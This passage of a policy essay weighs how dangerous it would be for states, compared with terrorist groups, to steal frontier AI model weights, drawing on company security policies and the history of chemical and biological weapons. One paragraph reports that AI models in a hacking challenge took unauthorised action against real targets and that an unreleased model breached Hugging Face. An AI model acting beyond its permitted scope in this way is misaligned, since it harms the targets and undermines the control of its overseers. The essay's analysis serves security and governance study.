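RAND also devised the scale that Google and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, use to discuss their security. After interviewing 32 experts, its researchers sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. From lowest to highest, the classes are amateurs; professionals looking for easy targets; criminal syndicates and insiders; routine operations by leading state hacking agencies; and those agencies' highest-priority operations. A company at Security Level 3 (SL3) should probably be able to stop a criminal syndicate, and one at SL4 a routine state operation. Only a company at SL5 should stop a leading cyber power that makes the theft a top priority. RAND observed that discussions of commercial companies often leave out such top-priority operations, and argued that discussions of AI had to consider them.

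Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a different security level for each dangerous capability. For models that would help people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, it recommends "SL2+", which is SL2 with added protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google reasons that the people who would gain most from such a model have low to medium resources and are therefore unlikely to be able to steal it. This reasoning is sensible but incomplete, because it leaves out capable states, which would gain less from the model but could steal it easily. Ignoring a capable state is safe only if the model would add almost nothing to what the state can already do, or if the state would show restraint, and Google's stated reasons don't address either point.

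Google accepts that well-resourced states might be interested in models that greatly assist cyberattacks. It still recommends SL2+ for these models, because defenders could use AI too and stronger security would slow innovation. It recommends SL3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI research, and SL4 for models that could replace any of its own AI research teams, though it says SL4 would have to apply to the whole industry. These are minimum levels, and Google says its actual security may often exceed them.

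Anthropic has been more explicit about which attackers it does not expect to stop. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, promised strong protection against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. This promise excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. The company expected its tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase these attackers' ability to do harm.

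Anthropic's February 2026 risk report kept the exclusion but gave another reason, that stopping such attackers would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's post, says the company repeated the exclusion in August and added that no frontier developer could yet keep these attackers out. Anthropic also expected stealing the weights to become more attractive by comparison as companies tighten their checks on customers and make it harder to imitate a model by copying its answers.

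Anthropic has therefore moved from arguing that theft by a capable state would add little danger to conceding that it could not prevent such a theft. It was not claiming in either case that states restrain themselves. But if a company cannot stop a state from stealing a model that would help the state do harm, the public is depending on that state's restraint.

The current policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations grow stricter as models become more capable:

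- If a model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, the developer should show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more dangerous.
- If it could replace the few hundred specialists able to develop new weapons of this kind, security should be roughly at SL4.
- If it could automate the work of top research teams, the developer should show that even users backed by "top-tier states" will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, including by theft.

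Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. In the October 2026 version of its safety roadmap, it aimed to harden its systems broadly by July 2027. It hoped to remain highly protected against "most attackers". It planned to run some systems in isolated environments soon, but doubted that it could move its work onto isolated networks within a year or two.

OpenAI's position is harder to summarise. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts severe risks into cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, and treats security separately. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic of the company's 2025 safety policy asked OpenAI to name the threats and actors it did and did not plan to withstand, as Anthropic had done. OpenAI was rewriting that policy again in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging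 Face*.

### Are state threats being neglected?

Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, criticise AI safety work for concentrating on a "lone wolf virus terrorist", which they think leaves threats from states and organised terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". They also want AI models tested separately for chemical weapons, because making these involves different steps from making a virus, so a model's virology score is a poor guide to how much it could help someone make sarin. They think companies cannot fix the problem alone, because companies lack classified intelligence about what states are doing and governments lack the companies' data on suspicious users.

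Anthropic's published analysis partly supports them. In its February report, Anthropic defined the threat of known chemical and biological weapons as one posed by individuals or small groups with limited resources, and gave priority to germs that could cause a pandemic. But in March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. The 2026 policy refers instead to a well-resourced team with millions of dollars and recently trained scientists. The team might or might not work for a government.

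Companies also have a practical reason to start with lone users. They can refuse these users' requests and close their accounts, but they have no such control over a government running its own copy. This explains where companies have put their effort, but it does not show that a government is less dangerous.

### What carries over from the weapons record

A state could hide its use of a stolen model at least as well as the Soviet Union hid its germ weapons work behind the civilian institutes of Biopreparat. That work needed factories, animals and tens of thousands of staff, whereas a model runs in an ordinary data centre, and the same copy can write business software and answer questions about weapons. However, the model cannot carry out an attack by itself. A state that wanted a biological weapon would still need laboratories, materials and people, which foreign intelligence services could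 look for.

Attribution would probably be harder than at Sverdlovsk, where proof took more than a decade. Investigators would have to establish who stole the model, who carried out the attack and whether the model had contributed to it. Developers can now see some misuse because it happens on their own services. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes cases tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen that Anthropic detected between December 2025 and August 2026. If a state ran its own copy, the developer would have no such record of its use. Banerjee notes in an informal blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, that a developer could recognise its model if the thief offered it to the public. A government that wanted to avoid blame would therefore keep the model private.

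The gas attacks on Halabja and Ghouta are relevant to how a government might use a model against its own people, but the most likely use is surveillance. The misuse Anthropic reported already included state surveillance. A model could help a secret police force read far more messages than its officers could, and foreign governments would be even less likely to punish that than they were to punish the use of gas. This would be serious repression, though not mass-casualty misuse. The gas attacks are weaker evidence about whether a government would use biological weapons, because a contagious disease may spread to its own soldiers and supporters.

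The evidence on accidents applies well to stolen AI models. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models with their normal safeguards off and internet access on. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the models took unauthorised action against real targets in ten runs. Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model restricted to selected users. Axios reports that an unreleased OpenAI model also breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A state that stole a model might likewise run it with few safeguards. Deterring that state from an attack would not prevent an accident, just as deterrence did not prevent the release caused by a missing filter at Sverdlovsk. The AI incidents are similar in cause but not yet in scale, since no deaths from them have been reported.

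### Where the comparison breaks down

A major power may have its own weapons specialists, in which case a model would add less to what it can do. Anthropic reported a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 per cent, though every plan contained critical failures. Experienced weapons scientists would presumably have scored much higher without the model, leaving less room for improvement.

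The same reasoning makes smaller programmes more worrying. Iraq had money and a determined government but too few experts, and its germ weapons would probably have worked badly. A model that could make up for a shortage of experts would help such a state more than it would have helped the Soviet Union, or would help a terrorist group with no laboratory.

States have other reasons to steal a model. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, reports that hackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used advanced AI agents at several stages of their operations, from reconnaissance to extracting data. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) says the greatest added risk comes from attackers working faster and on more targets with fewer resources. Banerjee thinks the most valuable model to steal would be an unreleased one that speeds up AI research,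 because it could help a lagging country catch up.

If states mostly want models for spying, military planning and research, any one theft is unlikely to lead to a massacre. But the original purpose does not limit later use. Syria built its chemical arsenal to deter Israel and eventually used it on Syrians. Switching a general-purpose model to a new task is much easier than converting an arsenal, because the owner only has to ask it different questions.

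Law and taboo would restrain a state with a stolen AI model less than they restrain a state with nerve agent. No treaty comparable to the CWC bans possession of a powerful AI model, and in the survey experiment on military strikes, Americans preferred cyberattacks to every other kind of strike. Existing treaties still forbid any chemical or biological weapon that a model helps to make, but they would apply only after the state had stolen the model and decided to use it for weapons.

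Open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights, reduce what a thief gains. Banerjee argues that if they are only a few months behind the best private models, a stolen copy is worth little more than a free one. The security blogger goes further and considers GLM 5.3, an openly available model, as capable as Mythos 5. Google's policy accounts for this by letting the company accept weaker security for a model no more capable than those already available to the public. The argument is weaker for models that companies use internally and have not released, which may be much further ahead. It also offers little reassurance about terrorists, who can download an open model as easily as a government can.

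The weapons record is most likely to mislead us about copying. Soviet germ weapons hardly spread, but such weapons are hard to transport and keep usable, and much of the necessary skill stayed with experienced people. Neither obstacle applies to model weights, although a thief would have as much reason for secrecy as Moscow had. Banerjee suggests that a thief might sell a copy to another state for $100 million or more, but he doubts that the market is large and thinks exposure would damage the thief's diplomatic relations.

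A government that sold nothing might still lose control of its copy to a corrupt official, a foreign spy or a successor regime. RAND knew of at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly by 2024. Frontier models are large files, which makes them harder to remove unnoticed, but a perfect copy doesn't need a specialist to maintain it. If a government fell, nobody could be sure how many copies of a model had left its computers, whereas Syria's new authorities could count the 75 cylinders that disappeared near Aleppo.

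### Major powers, pariah states and regimes facing revolt

Major powers are the most likely to steal a model, since they have the most skilled hackers and the most computing power. The closest precedents for them are the Soviet programme, which prepared for mass killing but is not known to have carried out a large attack, and Russia's alleged poisonings and alleged use of gas on the battlefield, which were far smaller than a massacre. A major power with a stolen model might similarly build military capabilities in secret and use some of them in small, deniable attacks. These cases give little reason to expect it to start a pandemic that would reach its own cities, and more reason to expect preparations that could go badly wrong or be ready for use in a major war.

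The record does not support treating small pariah states and terrorists as equally hard to deter, although Hendrycks and colleagues group them together. Iraq was a pariah in January 1991 and still held back its chemical and biological warheads, and North Korea has no known record of using its chemical weapons in war. Aum Shinrikyo, by contrast, used sarin within a few years of learning to make it. A better reason to keep models from pariah states is that they have more to gain. Many have laboratories and a military budget but lack top specialists, and North Korea's hackers have already shown an interest in AI. The country's presumed role in the airport murder of Kim Jong-nam also suggests that fear of retaliation would not prevent small attacks.

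Governments facing revolt have the worst record. Assad in Syria and Saddam in March 1991 both gassed rebels, and foreign threats affected their choice of chemical more than their willingness to attack. Yet such a government may have the least use for a frontier model in a massacre. Dropping chlorine on a village does not take an AI system, and a model would be more useful for finding and arresting the rebels' supporters. Few governments in this position could steal a frontier model themselves, so they would probably need to get one from an ally. Foreign companies and governments helped Iraq build its chemical weapons, and handing over a copied file would be easier to hide than supervising the construction of a factory.

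A state can also move from one of these groups to another, as Syria did after the uprising of 2011, so a stable government could steal a model and misuse it years later in a crisis. Models go out of date much faster than nerve agent factories, which reduces this danger, but an old model may still be capable enough to help make a weapon.

### How much restraint would be enough?

To compare a state with a terrorist group, one can multiply the chance that each steals the model, the chance that it then uses the model in a mass-casualty attack, and the number of deaths that the model adds:

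expected harm = chance of theft × chance of misuse × added deaths

The last term covers only the difference the model makes. If a state could kill 9,000 people without the model and 10,000 with it, the model adds 1,000 deaths. All the figures below are invented to show how the reasoning works, not estimates.

Suppose that over five years a terrorist group has a 0.5 per cent chance of stealing a frontier model. If it succeeds, it has a 50 per cent chance of using the model in an attack, which would kill 1,000 more people than it could have killed otherwise. The expected harm is 0.005 × 0.5 × 1,000, or 2.5 deaths. Now suppose that a major power has a 20 per cent chance of stealing the model, and that using it would also add 1,000 deaths to an attack. If the major power were as willing to attack as the group, the expected harm would be 100 deaths. For the expected harm to be only 2.5 deaths,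 the major power's chance of using the stolen model in an attack would have to be 1.25 per cent, or one in 80.

The table gives the same calculation for the other kinds of state. The last column shows the chance of misuse at which each state would be exactly as dangerous as the terrorist group.

| Actor | Chance of theft | Added deaths | Break-even chance of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist group | 0.5% | 1,000 | 50% (assumed) |
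| Major power | 20% | 1,000 | 1.25% |
| Pariah state | 5% | 5,000 | 1% |
| Regime facing revolt | 0.5% | 2,000 | 25% |

A state is the lesser danger only if its restraint outweighs its other advantages. The pariah state here is ten times as likely as the group to steal the model and would add five times as many deaths by misusing it, so to be the lesser danger it must be less than one-fiftieth as likely to misuse the model once it has it. Anyone who argues that states are less dangerous because they are more restrained than terrorists therefore has to show how much more restrained they are.

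The historical cases are only a rough check on these thresholds. Governments carried out mass-casualty attacks in about a third of the wars, counted earlier, in which the enemy could not reply in kind. That is above the 25 per cent threshold, so on these numbers a regime at war with its own people would be slightly more dangerous than the terrorist group. But the figure comes from governments that already had chemical or biological weapons. A government that had only a model would still have to make the weapon, so its chance of misuse should be lower.

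A clean record over a small number of cases proves little about major powers. If something has not happened in n independent trials, we can be about 95 per cent confident only that its chance is below 3/n per trial. Showing that major powers misuse such a capability less than 1.25 per cent of the time would therefore take about 240 independent cases in which one was tempted to attack and did not. The 19 owners of chemical weapons since 1946 are far too few, and counting their years of ownership instead does not help, because one calm year between the same two enemies is not independent of the next. Major powers may well be restrained enough to meet that threshold, but the record is too short to show it, so anyone who is confident that they are must be relying on an argument about motives, such as fear of nuclear retaliation.

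Changing the assumptions can make either states or terrorists the greater concern. With ten equally dangerous terrorist groups instead of one, every state's break-even figure would be ten times higher. The major power would need a 12.5 per cent chance of misuse to match the groups combined. The regime facing revolt could not match them even if it were certain to misuse the model, because its break-even figure would exceed 100 per cent. If an equally capable open-weight model appeared, nobody would need to steal one. This would shift the concern towards terrorists, who are held back most by being bad at theft. Against a single group, the major power's break-even figure would rise to 50 per cent and the pariah state's to 10 per cent.

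Leaks have the opposite effect. If the major power would never misuse the model but might lose a copy to the terrorist group, the group's chance of getting the model this way is 20 per cent multiplied by the chance of a leak. Once the chance of a leak exceeds 2.5 per cent, the group is more likely to get the model through the state than by stealing it from the developer, so even a perfectly restrained state could be the main route to an attack. This is the strongest reason for developers to keep major powers out even if they trust those powers not to attack anyone, and the Soviet record offers little reassurance about leaks.

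### The weapons treaties as precedents for AI

Hersman and Nelson present the Geneva Protocol and the BWC as evidence that diplomacy can save lives, and want governments to act on AI with the same determination. They are right that governments agreed on broad bans before the worst had happened with germ weapons. But the BWC had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a weapons programme in secret despite having signed it. An AI agreement without inspectors would restrain the countries that meant to comply and give the others a reason to hide their work.

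Hendrycks and colleagues borrow a more practical idea, control over ingredients. They compare advanced AI chips to fissile material and to the chemicals used to make weapons, and want governments to know where the chips are. Chips are physical objects made in a small number of factories, so inspectors could count them much as the OPCW counts declared chemicals. Counting chips could work reasonably well against a country trying to train a frontier model in secret, but it would do less against one that had stolen a finished model, since running a single copy takes relatively few chips.

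Anthropic gives a future agreement an even larger role. It recommends that developers across the industry defend against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, while those inside would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights. This relies on the claim that agreements restrain states, since membership would replace some security measures. The Soviet Union, Assad's Syria and Russia each broke a weapons treaty while they were members of it. Anthropic does require the regime to be credible and to enforce its rules, a standard that the BWC has never met. The CWC comes closer, but mainly for the weapons that its members declare.

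Verification would be harder for weights than for chemicals. Inspectors in Syria could measure the declared chemicals and watch them leave the country. If a government handed back a stolen model, nobody could confirm that it had deleted every copy. Inspectors might do better by checking which models a data centre is running. Anthropic has built a prototype that tests whether its system's answers come from a particular set of weights, in order to protect its own systems. A similar tool might one day let a government show that a declared data centre was running only declared models. As with the CWC, the problem of undeclared sites would remain.

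A treaty could instead ban harmful uses but not possession, as the Geneva Protocol did. Governments might accept this more readily, because they want AI for many lawful purposes and would not have to open their data centres. But inspectors would have nothing to check until someone had carried out an attack. The victims would then have to persuade other governments to punish the violation, as Iran had to in the 1980s.
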